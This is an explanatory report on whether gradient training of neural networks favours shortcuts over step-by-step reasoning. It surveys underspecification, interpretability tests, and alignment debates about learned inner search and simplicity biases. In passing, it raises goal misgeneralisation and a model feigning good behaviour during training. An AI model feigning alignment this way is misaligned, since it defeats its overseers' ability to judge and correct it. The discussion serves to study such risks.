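# Does gradient training favour shortcuts over reasoning?

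## The question and what would count as an answer

Gradient training is the standard method of fitting a neural network to data. A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a text or a photograph into an output such as a word or a label. Training starts from random weights and makes repeated small adjustments until the outputs on a large set of examples score well. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. For many tasks, several procedures would have scored equally well. Some work through the problem, while others exploit a regularity in the examples that makes the work unnecessary. Researchers disagree about whether training favours the procedures that skip the work, partly because they mean different things by the question.

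### What the loss measures

Take a language model that has to name the last stop of a delivery route. Its training texts look like this:

> A van starts in Arden. From Corby it drives to Dunmore. From Arden it drives to Brill. From Brill it drives to Corby. The Dunmore parcels are heavy, and the Dunmore shop closes at five.

The answer is Dunmore. A reader can find it by following the van from Arden to Brill to Corby to Dunmore, since no leg of the trip starts from Dunmore. A reader can also find it by counting, since Dunmore is named three times and every other town twice. We assume that the remarks about parcels and shops in every training text are about the last stop, so the last stop is always the town named most often.

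For each text the model outputs a probability for every town, and the loss turns these probabilities into a score, where low is good. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. A model that gives Dunmore a probability of 0.2 incurs a loss of about 1.61, and one that gives it 0.9 a loss of about 0.11. Summed over all training texts x with right answers y, the loss is

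L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where θ stands for all the weights. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one slope per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Training moves every weight a small step the other way,

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

with η as the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss depends on the texts, the right answers and the model's probabilities, but not on how the model arrived at those probabilities. So if one setting of the weights counts names and another follows the van, but both give the same probabilities on every training text, they have the same loss. Fresh texts from the same source don't distinguish them, because the last stop is the most frequently named town there too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training set-up underspecified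 when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on such held-out data. They argue that a set-up sensitive only to that performance returns an arbitrary one of these predictors. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) likewise treats it as a matter of definition that a loss computed on one kind of data does not determine performance on other kinds.

Training may still favour counting or following, even though the loss depends only on the network's outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of how the loss changes with the outputs and how the outputs change with the weights. The second factor depends on the network's architecture and current weights, so a network that already partly counts names may need only a small change in its weights to count properly, but a large one to chain legs. Any bias towards one procedure must come from this factor, the starting weights,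 the order of the data, or extras such as a penalty on large weights. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process settle on one of the many solutions that fit the data equally well.

Scoring more of a model's output narrows down which procedure it could be using, but doesn't settle the question. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, scored language models on the order of a set of objects after every reshuffle and still found two different procedures, sometimes in models that differed only in the order of their training data. Even networks that agree on every possible input can work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that draw much the same symmetrical skull. One visibly represents the symmetry, while conventionally trained networks usually have two separate, entangled pathways for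 the two sides.

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, care about this because tests of behaviour, like the loss, can't identify the mechanism behind a model's answers. A dispatcher could check the counting model on a thousand ordinary routes, find nothing wrong, and then send a driver to the wrong town the first day that a shop in mid-route attracted the most remarks. With more capable systems, people also worry about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether test scores predict behaviour in deployment depends on the mechanism inside the model.

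Researchers disagree about how much a model's reasons matter. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that to trust these systems, we want them to get the right answer for the right reason, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do. Bubeck's approach has little downside when people can easily check each answer, as with a computer-checked proof, but many uses of AI have no such check.

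### Shortcuts, exact shortcuts and reasoning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term shortcut learning and defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as real-world use. In its account, only some rules fit the training data, only some of those also work on new data from the same source, and only the intended solution still works when the data differ systematically. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using images in which stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, size or position, and the images contained no information about which one the designers intended. It used position.

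That definition identifies a shortcut by its failure. For problems with several steps, this report also defines it by its procedure. A shortcut solution is a learned procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution (the kind of data used in training) by using a regularity that may not hold elsewhere, instead of working through the steps. Counting names is an example. A reasoning-based solution computes intermediate results and uses them to reach the answer. In the example, it finds Brill, uses Brill to find Corby, and uses Corby to find Dunmore.

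Some procedures fit neither description well. If a text lists only legs that the van drives, and the van never returns to a town, the last stop is the only town that a leg enters but none leaves. Under these conditions, a network could look for that town without tracing the stops in between and always be right. It could also join legs in pairs, combining Arden to Brill and Brill to Corby into Arden to Corby, then join the results in pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for eight legs and six for 64.

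Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied solutions of this pairwise type in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They use "shortcut" in a different sense, for a network whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps and whose output is still right on every input of the given length. Here, "exact shortcut" means a procedure that skips the step-by-step route but is correct on every input up to a given length. Exact shortcuts are not sharply distinct from reasoning, since the joined legs are intermediate results that the network uses. They are not sharply distinct from ordinary shortcuts either. Liu and colleagues observe that a network that has only partly learned an exact shortcut can fail in the same way as one that relies on a spurious cue, for instance because it works from a running total and large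 totals were rare in its training data.

Reasoning can also differ in where its steps happen. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, with a fixed number of layers and so a fixed number of sequential steps. Latent reasoning happens in the activations, the numbers that the layers compute, and its steps don't appear in the text. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text that the model produces before its answer. Every written token feeds into the passes that follow, so writing adds sequential computation.

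Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe written and hidden reasoning as the same two steps. The model generates a trace from the input, then generates an answer from the input and the trace. The trace consists of either words or hidden states, which carry very different amounts of information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a written token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 41,000 bits.

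Evidence about written reasoning shouldn't be treated as evidence about reasoning inside a single forward pass, even though the two share a form. A model may write out Arden, Brill, Corby, Dunmore and still take its final answer from a count of names. Another may write nothing and chain the legs in a single pass. A model that can't chain ten legs in one pass may do it reliably in writing, so the verdict on its reasoning depends on which kind is being asked about. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that asking for written steps changes the text and also gives the model more computation, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't show which of them helped.

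### Three tests

To find out which procedure a network uses, researchers mainly test it on inputs where the regularity doesn't hold, look inside the network for intermediate results, or vary the number of steps and the computation available. If a network handles one leg, or one round of joining, per layer, the procedures for the route task should produce the following results.

| Procedure | Remarks name a mid-route town | Intermediate results in use | Longer routes |
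|---|---|---|---|
| Counting names | Wrong answer | None | Little effect |
| Following the van leg by leg | Right answer | Each stop in turn | Fails once legs outnumber layers |
| Joining legs in pairs | Right answer | Joined legs | Fails much later, since each layer doubles the reach |

The most direct method is to break the regularity. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, chosen so that the shortcut and the reasoning-based solution give different answers. For example, if the remarks concern Brill's parcels and Brill's shop, counting gives Brill, while following the van gives Dunmore. Geirhos and colleagues ask that such a test have a clear shift in the data and a well-defined right answer, and that it be difficult for current models.

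A pass rules out only the regularity that the experimenter thought to break. A network that just picks the town that no leg leaves would pass here, and would fail only if the text also mentioned legs that the van never drives. A failure is ambiguous too, because a network that does follow the van may fail for an unrelated reason, such as a text longer than any in training. Some of the trouble that Liu and colleagues saw on long inputs came from unfamiliar position codes, the numbers that mark a token's position in the text. It is also hard to know which inputs are new to a language model that has trained on much of the internet. For doubtful cases, Geirhos and colleagues propose not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result adequately. That is a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that the network used the shortcut.

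Looking inside the network takes more work. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a quantity, such as the van's first stop, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the first stop, or, as Barez and colleagues also warn, later layers may never use the information. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied addition and found carried digits that probes could decode but interventions could not reliably control.

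The usual next step is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from another input and checks whether the output depends on it. For example, two texts might both contain the legs Brill to Dunmore and Corby to Elland, and differ only in the van's first leg, which is Arden to Brill in one and Arden to Corby in the other. The right answers are Dunmore and Elland, respectively. The researcher runs the network on the Corby text and saves the activation that seems to hold the first stop, then runs the network on the Brill text and replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the output switches from Dunmore to Elland, that is good evidence that the network uses the first stop to find the last.

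Patching can produce both false negatives and false positives. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour from whether it is necessary for that behaviour. Neither implies the other. If the network holds two copies of the first stop, spoiling one changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the first stop plays no part. Some networks also have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how false positives can arise. Patching along a badly chosen direction can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, so the output changes by a route the network doesn't ordinarily use.

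To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) likewise found that several algorithms can match the same network. So "this network follows the van" means little unless the researcher restricts the map, often to linear functions, and holds rival algorithms to the same standard.

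The counterpart of patching for written reasoning is to edit the steps and see whether the answer changes. This test can mislead. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model reading a finished chain tends to copy whatever answer the text states, even though the same model needed the steps when writing the chain.

Varying the number of legs in a route shows how accuracy changes with length. If a network follows one leg per layer, accuracy should drop once the legs outnumber the layers, and adding layers or letting the network write out intermediate steps should restore it. Accuracy should also fall before that point as errors accumulate. If each leg has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a route of 10 legs comes out right about 82% of the time and a route of 30 legs about 55%. The accuracy of counting names depends instead on how much more often one town is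 named than the others.

A flat curve still doesn't show that a network is counting, because joining legs in pairs would also give a nearly flat curve, with only one extra round each time the route doubles. A falling curve doesn't prove that the network follows the van either, since longer routes also have more names to count and look less like the training texts. Wang notes that on some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the gain from written steps, so extra computation can help regardless of the steps' content. Wang therefore wants experiments that hold computation fixed while changing that content, and finds that most existing work doesn't do this.

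The tests are stronger in combination. Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what a probe should find at each depth under different procedures. The third layer should hold the right state for roughly the first three steps if the model processes one step per layer, or the first eight if it joins steps in pairs. But they treat a match as necessary, not sufficient, for concluding that the model uses a given procedure.

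### Three meanings of "favours"

Even if every test showed that a particular network counts names, that would be little evidence about training in general. Runs that are identical except for the random seed can end in different shortcuts, according to D'Amour and colleagues, so a claim about what training favours is a claim about many runs. Such a claim can also mean several things.

"Favour" may mean that training finds shortcuts before reasoning. Researchers can check this by saving copies of the network during training and testing each one. An early copy might count names, while the finished network follows the van.

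"Favour" may mean that training prefers the shortcut when both solutions fit the data equally well. The route data suit this reading because counting and following agree on every training text, so only inductive bias can decide between them. Geirhos and colleagues say gradient training is biased towards simple functions, whereas D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice as arbitrary. Both could be partly right if training tends towards simple functions but outcomes vary widely.

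Some well-known shortcuts have no bearing on this reading. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors' judgement may have used information that wasn't in the image, so a classifier needed the marks to get the best possible score. A network's use of them is therefore evidence of what the loss rewards, not of a preference between solutions that score equally well.

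The claim may instead be that the shortcut remains when training ends. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 training texts the most frequently named town is not the last stop. Counting town names then leaves some loss that following the van would remove. Training might replace counting with following, keep counting and memorise the exceptions, or build a mixture. Some of the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained learned a quick partial rule first and kept it as a component of the final procedure. If the data contain no exceptions, counting can bring the loss close to zero, and the gradient shrinks with it, so further training changes the weights little. A study that stops training early and one that trains for much longer may therefore report opposite results without contradicting each other.

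## Arguments about which kind of program training selects

Between 2019 and 2022, alignment researchers argued about which kind of program inductive bias would favour on tasks that reward planning. Some expected inner search, a learned procedure that considers or constructs candidate plans while the network runs and selects among them by an objective. Others expected a large collection of rules of thumb, each suited to situations that came up in training. This mattered to them because a network with inner search has an objective of its own, which may not be the one its makers intended. The dispute also bears on whether a model would feign good behaviour during training, since feigning takes reasoning that the task doesn't need.

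Inner search is only one kind of reasoning-based solution. A network that follows the delivery van from Arden to Dunmore works through the steps, but it isn't searching because it never chooses between routes. Training could therefore avoid inner search without favouring shortcuts. The arguments about search and about reasoning in general still overlap a good deal, because following the van and searching for a route both take more sequential steps than recalling an answer, and both can replace a long list of answers with a short rule.

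### Why a short search might replace a long list

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the case that training favours search. It starts from the claim that some tasks need a very complex policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, while training tends to select less complex procedures. A search procedure is a compressed version of the policy it produces, because the weights only have to encode how to look for good actions. The paper gives the example of a single long maze. A general path-finder has a shorter description than a list of every turn, so a training process that favoured short descriptions could produce a network that solves all mazes after training on only one.

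Whether the path-finder is shorter than a store of memorised answers depends on how many routes the network has to handle. In a maze of 100 cells, laid out as a 10-by-10 grid, a route from one fixed start to one fixed exit has at most 99 moves. With four directions, each move takes two bits, so the route takes at most 198 bits. Hardly any path-finding program is that short. But if the network has to give the best first move from any cell to any other, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of cells, and a table of first moves takes 19,800 bits. A path-finder needs only a few lines of code and a map. The grid has 180 places where a wall could stand between neighbouring cells, so the map takes 180 bits. In a square maze of 10,000 cells, the table would take almost 200 million bits and the map only about 20,000.

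Hubinger and colleagues also have an argument from the variety of tasks, with a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training supplies P bits in total. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and it spreads the remainder over N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Each situation then receives

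(P − f(x)) / N + x

and they assume that training picks the x that makes this largest. To see how it behaves, let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x². With one situation, the best x is half a bit, so search is hardly worth having. With 100 situations the best x is 50, which gives each situation 125 bits, against 100 without search. With 1,000 situations all of the training effort should go into search, for 100 bits each instead of 10.

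Hubinger and colleagues call this a sketch and list several of its weaknesses. It is unclear what counts as one situation. The fixed maze could count as one or 9,900, and its 9,900 questions don't need completely different policies, since they all share the same walls. The finished network also has limited computation, which limits x. They also grant that for many models of the time, which used vastly more computation in training than in running, it seemed best for training to do most of the optimising and leave a network of finely tuned heuristics. But they expected training to favour search more as tasks became more diverse.

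### What a search costs to run

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, gives much more weight to the limit on computation. The usual measure of a program's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the same output, which ignores running time. A procedure that shuffles a list at random until it is in order is very short, but so slow that it is nearly useless. Human programmers care about short code because their own time is expensive. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov's illustrative limits are 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any of this capacity that the network uses to examine candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy.

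In the fixed maze, a network with the table can produce its answer in one step. The simplest search marks the goal, then in each round marks every cell that is open to a marked one, until the marks reach a neighbour of the starting cell. The number of rounds grows with the length of the path, up to 98. At one round per step, a 50-step network would fail on the longest paths, while the table, at about 2.5 kilobytes, would fit easily into its weights. Training can therefore favour the table even though the search is short to write down.

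The network could also search by storing the distances between all pairs of nearby cells and repeatedly joining the pairs through every possible midpoint. In a 100-cell maze, each round takes about a million combinations (100 × 100 × 100) and doubles the length of path covered, so seven rounds cover every path. This is the same method as joining the legs of the van's route in pairs, and it fits comfortably within Vendrov's budget. It no longer fits at 1,000 cells, where each round takes a billion combinations.

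If the maze changes in every episode and the network is shown the new layout, a table for the old maze is useless. Nobody could store a table for every new maze either, because 180 possible walls give 2¹⁸⁰ layouts, or about 10⁵⁴, though many of them cut some cells off from the rest. Vendrov grants an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. A network loses little by searching in these domains, so a bias towards simple programs could be enough to make training select search.

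Even here, which program training selects depends a good deal on the scoring. If the mazes have no loops and the network gets full marks for reaching the goal by any route, it can follow the right-hand wall. This method requires no search and always succeeds, although it may take nearly 200 moves. It is a shortcut because it relies on the absence of loops. Training would favour replacing it only if the scoring penalised long routes.

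| Procedure | What the weights must hold | Sequential steps per move | After a redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of first moves | 9,900 answers | 1 | Useless |
| Flooding from the goal | A rule and the map | Up to 98 | Works with the new map |
| Joining distances | A rule and the map | 7 rounds, each very wide | Works with the new map |
| Right hand on the wall | A rule | 1 | Works if there are no loops |

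A transformer can't store one rule and reuse it at several steps of a forward pass. *Searching for Search* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that a transformer layer can't pass information back to itself and that different layers don't share weights. Training therefore has to learn a separate copy of a subroutine for each time a search uses it in a forward pass. Fifty rounds of flooding would take fifty copies of the flooding rule, so the search would lose the short description that the compression argument relies on. I find this objection more damaging than the one about the computation search takes to run, because it challenges the compression argument on its own terms.

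Both objections are about a single forward pass. A model that reasons in writing runs the same weights again for every token, so it can reuse one copy of a subroutine. The arguments from 2022 are therefore weaker for today's models when they reason in writing than when they answer immediately.

### Search without trying everything

Vendrov defined search as evaluating candidates and returning the best one. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that this is a poor picture of how good searchers work. A person planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a free slot in the calendar, since time is the tightest constraint, and then picks a shop close to where they'll be, rather than generating hundreds of complete trips and scoring them.

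Wentworth calls the general method problem relaxation. It involves dropping most of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using that solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the goal, and the length of that line is a rough estimate of the distance left. The path-finding algorithm A* uses such estimates to decide which partial routes to extend first. The same way of estimating works for any goal in the maze. Wentworth thinks this is typical, because heuristics come from constraints in the environment, and many different goals are subject to the same constraints. If so, a network could search efficiently without learning new heuristics for each goal.

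The other half of Wentworth's reply is about recursion. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different endpoint. A procedure that accepts any goal can call itself on such subproblems. Wentworth argues that training should therefore favour one general procedure over many specialised ones, provided the tasks vary enough and the architecture can express the general procedure.

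Responding to the first point in a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called general-purpose ways of generating heuristics a strong argument for expecting something like A*, and now considered it substantially more likely despite the computation needed to run it. Vendrov accepted the argument about recursion for recurrent architectures, in which a network feeds its state back into itself, but not for transformers. Vendrov still rejected the claim that training favours compact programs.

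Some of the disagreement was about what the word "search" means. Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as anything that takes a problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Vendrov counts A* as a central example of search but excludes methods that compute the best answer directly, such as the standard way of solving a set of linear equations. Other commenters worried that Wentworth's definition would include lookup tables, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

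That reply needs some care, because in the maze a network with the complete table accepts any of the 99 other cells as a goal and gives the right first move, just as a network that floods the maze does. Nobody could tell the two apart by their answers within the fixed maze. Hubinger and colleagues had avoided this problem by defining search by what happens inside the system, including an objective that the system explicitly represents. Wentworth's definition is easier to defend as a prediction about capable systems, but it leaves open much of what Hubinger's group wanted to know about the internals, since a network may be able to pursue many goals without storing its own goal in any one place.

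### Circuits that many examples reinforce

So far the argument has been about which finished program is simplest. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits*, looks instead at how training produces a program. A circuit here is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. In Pope's example, the network has to memorise two training examples. It can use two circuits, one for each, or one circuit that handles both. Training reinforces each separate circuit only when its own example comes up, and training on everything else erodes it in between. Training reinforces the combined circuit twice as often.

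A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the network's score for the right answer on example i is

z_i = a_i + s

where a_i is the strength of a memory for that example alone and s is the strength of a circuit that helps equally on all n examples. If p_i is the probability that the network gives the right answer, then under the usual loss a_i grows in proportion to 1 − p_i, and s grows in proportion to the sum of 1 − p_i over all the examples. When everything starts from zero, s stays n times as large as each a_i. With two examples the shared circuit supplies two-thirds of the score, and with 100 examples it supplies 99%.

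The calculation makes the strong assumption that both kinds of circuit already exist and work equally well per unit of strength. Pope expects the separate circuits to form first because they are easier to find, and the general ones to absorb them gradually. Commenting on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that most networks probably do learn by combining shallow circuits into more general ones. But Shah doubted that this explains the cases Pope had in mind, in which small networks memorise arithmetic answers and learn the rule much later. The gradients are tiny once the memorised answers are nearly right, and Shah thought such tasks might have no intermediate solutions to combine.

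Pope also uses "general" in a narrower sense than usual, for the number of training examples on which a circuit gives the right prediction, and says explicitly that it doesn't mean working on new data. In the delivery texts, counting town names and following the van both give the right answer every time, so they are equally general in this sense and the mechanism doesn't favour either. Pope's argument is therefore against memorising, and it doesn't rule out shortcuts that work on all of the training data.

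Exceptions change this. In the earlier case, counting names fails on 5 of every 100 texts. If a network that counts names gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on the other 95 texts and 0.01 on those 5, a circuit that follows the van would get a push of 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 from the ordinary texts and 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 from the exceptions. So 84% of the push would come from 5% of the data. A circuit that memorised a single exception would get a push of only 0.99.

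The push does nothing, however, if there is no circuit to strengthen. A network that can find the van's first stop but can't yet use it to find the second may not benefit from the part that works. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same problem for search, which they call reachability: gradient descent needs a path along which performance improves more or less steadily, and a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* concludes that training tends to end in combinations of shallow circuits, because once a network has a strategy that reduces the loss reasonably well, refining it is easier than replacing it, even if the replacement would be simpler.

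Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues recently developed an idea similar to Pope's in work on language models. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, they propose that examples with shared gradients lead a model to shared solutions, which then generalise, and they use this to explain how circuits emerge. Like Pope's idea, this doesn't settle whether training favours a shortcut or reasoning, because examples can share a shortcut too.

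### Heuristics with triggers

Alex Turner, who developed a theory of human values with Pope, expects training to produce something less unified than a search with one objective. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that past reinforcement has formed and particular contexts activate. For example, someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

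Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, applies the same idea to trained networks. The paper describes a loss function as a tool that "chisels" circuits into a network and doesn't have to resemble what it produces. Training an AI to collect diamonds might produce something such as a subroutine that, when a diamond is nearby, proposes going to it as a goal for planning. A network trained on mazes might similarly head for the exit when it is in view, turn round at dead ends, and plan a route only at unfamiliar junctions.

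Turner doesn't rule out search, since a heuristic can call on planning when the situation warrants it. Turner and Wentworth disagree about whether heuristics or search controls behaviour overall. In a passage that Vendrov quotes, Wentworth says we can probably rule out a spread of computations triggered by situations, insofar as it is much less compact than an explicit search with simple objectives. If training doesn't favour compactness in this sense, that argument fails and Turner's picture remains possible, but this doesn't show that it is right. Turner's main precedent is a theory of how people come to have values, which is contested and describes a different learning system.

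### Short, fast or small

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that training favours simple solutions, but they measure simplicity differently. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favour search and a penalty on running time to disfavour it. They also conjectured that neither the shallowest nor the smallest logic circuit for a problem could contain a search.

Ordinary training imposes neither penalty directly. The architecture fixes the running time in advance, and the usual explicit penalty, weight decay, acts on the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Vendrov argues that a small norm differs from a short description. Suppose a network needs a total effect of 1. It could use one cue with a weight of 1, or 100 cues that always agree in training, each with a weight of 0.01. The squared weights add up to 1 in the first case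 and 0.01 in the second. Weight decay therefore favours the 100 cues, although a rule that uses one cue has a shorter description. The comparison is harder in deeper networks, and researchers have measured it mainly on small tasks.

Wentworth expects compactness even without a penalty, because a procedure that needs fewer weights to have particular values leaves the others free to vary. More settings of the weights therefore implement it, and training is more likely to land on one of them. For example, if each needed weight must lie within a particular sixteenth of its range, a procedure that needs 50 fewer weights takes up 16⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, times as much of the space of possible weight settings.

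Vendrov objected that in that case people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas in 2022 performance dropped sharply beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, who works on the theory of neural networks, replied that having half of the directions free would already be a lot, and that free directions needn't correspond to individual weights that can be deleted. Pope cites an experiment in support of the volume argument. Researchers drew random weights until a network fit the training data. The network generalised, and its predictions on new data correlated strongly with those of normally trained networks. This supports a bias towards simple functions, but it is weaker evidence about which internal procedure computes them.

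Vendrov said at the time that a proof linking weight norm to description length would be a crux. *Proof idea: SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) has since sketched a related link, in which Bayesian learning on recurrent networks could be equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers all programs consistent with the data and gives a program of length ℓ a starting weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Bushnaq's version limits the programs' length, running time and memory. This partly reconciles the two camps, because it rules out searches too slow for the network but still strongly favours short programs among those that fit. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound on such a learner's prediction error that also holds on data unlike the training data.

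The weak point of this argument is its assumption that training is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner considers all settings of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent moves from one setting to a nearby one. Bushnaq treats gradient training as a low-compute approximation of Bayesian learning. *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* objects that local learning is basically a different algorithm, so it doubts that the Bayesian account explains why deep learning generalises.

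*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the case for simple programs. Furman hypothesises that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. The evidence includes networks in which researchers have found such algorithms, and the finding that the same network can memorise random labels yet generalises when the labels are real. But Furman acknowledges the same gap. Nobody has explained how gradient descent, which only follows slopes, could detect that one program is shorter than another. Furman suspects that the answer depends on how weights map to functions and which programs that map places close together.

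In the discussion under the post, Furman uses pseudorandom functions to show how much the two kinds of learning can differ. These are short programs whose outputs look random to any fast observer. A Bayesian learner with unlimited computation would find such a program quickly, but gradient training can't in any reasonable time, because otherwise it could break standard cryptography. Furman adds that what a network learns early may shape what it learns later, which doesn't happen to an ideal Bayesian learner. So even if following the van were the shorter program, a network that had already learned to count town names might never learn it.

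## What can be proved in simplified models

For some very simple networks, theorists can prove that learning one cue makes it harder to learn another. These proofs need drastic simplifications because in a real network, how each weight changes depends on nearly all the others. The simplifications deserve as much attention as the theorems, since several of them build in the part of a reasoning-based solution that would be hardest for the network to learn.

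### A learned cue slows the others

Suppose the model only has to decide whether the van ends in Dunmore or in Elland. It outputs one number, positive for Dunmore and negative for Elland. The margin m is the size of that number if the answer is right, and minus its size if the answer is wrong. The usual loss for two answers, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e^(−m)). Under this loss each text pushes its own margin up with a force of

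1 / (1 + e^m)

The force is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. The model therefore learns about one seventy-fifth as much from a text it already gets right with a margin of 5 as it did from that text at the start. The force shrinks for every part of the network, including parts that contributed nothing to the margin. If counting town names produced the whole margin of 5, the weights that could follow the van receive a force of only 0.007.

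To see how much this matters, let c be the part of the margin that comes from counting and f the part that comes from following, and suppose that counting responds nine times as fast to the same push:

dc/dt = 9 / (1 + e^m), df/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m), with m = c + f

If counting and following the van both start from zero, following always supplies a tenth of the margin, so it has contributed 0.5 when the margin reaches 5. Trained alone for the same time, following would have reached about 2.6. It can still reach 2.6 alongside counting, but only when the total margin reaches 26, which takes more than a billion times as long as reaching 5 and is too slow to matter.

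*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for a version of this effect, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues extended the idea to features that differ in strength. Their simplest demonstration uses two classes of points in a plane. When the classes interlock, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap that a straight line fits through. The network then uses only the horizontal coordinate, so its boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

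Their theorem concerns networks so wide that the output stays close to a linear function of the weights throughout training. In this setting a feature is a fixed direction, which depends only on the starting weights and the data. Each feature has a strength s, and z* is how strongly the network responds to it at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

In words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the training examples mix them. If each feature had its own separate examples, there would be no starvation, since learning one feature would not reduce the push from the other's examples. (The calculation with the van is cruder than the theorem. If two cues appeared in the same proportion in every text, the formal definition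 would treat them as one feature.)

The proof assumes a very wide network, two possible answers, two features that mix only slightly, and some weight decay. It also replaces the exact training equations with an approximation. Pezeshki and colleagues tested the idea outside these assumptions by penalising large outputs directly, which in their linear model removes the interaction between features. They used images of digits whose colours mostly matched the label in training and mostly contradicted it in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 24% to 68%, although they chose its settings with access to the test images. The penalised network still learned the colours, but it also learned the shapes.

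They also discuss a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Once a network learns to read the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. In their view, the problem is that learning stops there, not that the arrows are present. They add that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also holds in the new data, because ignoring the weaker features then protects the network from overfitting.

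Nothing in the theorem makes the shortcut the stronger feature. If following the van were quicker to learn than counting, it would starve counting. So starvation explains why an early lead lasts, but not why shortcuts would get that lead. The theorem also leaves out what makes following the van hard. The network has to find the second stop from the first, which means building a new internal quantity out of an old one. A network in the linear regime can't do this, because it only changes how much weight it gives to features it had at the start. Treating "following the van" as one of these features assumes that the network had the quantities it needs from the start.

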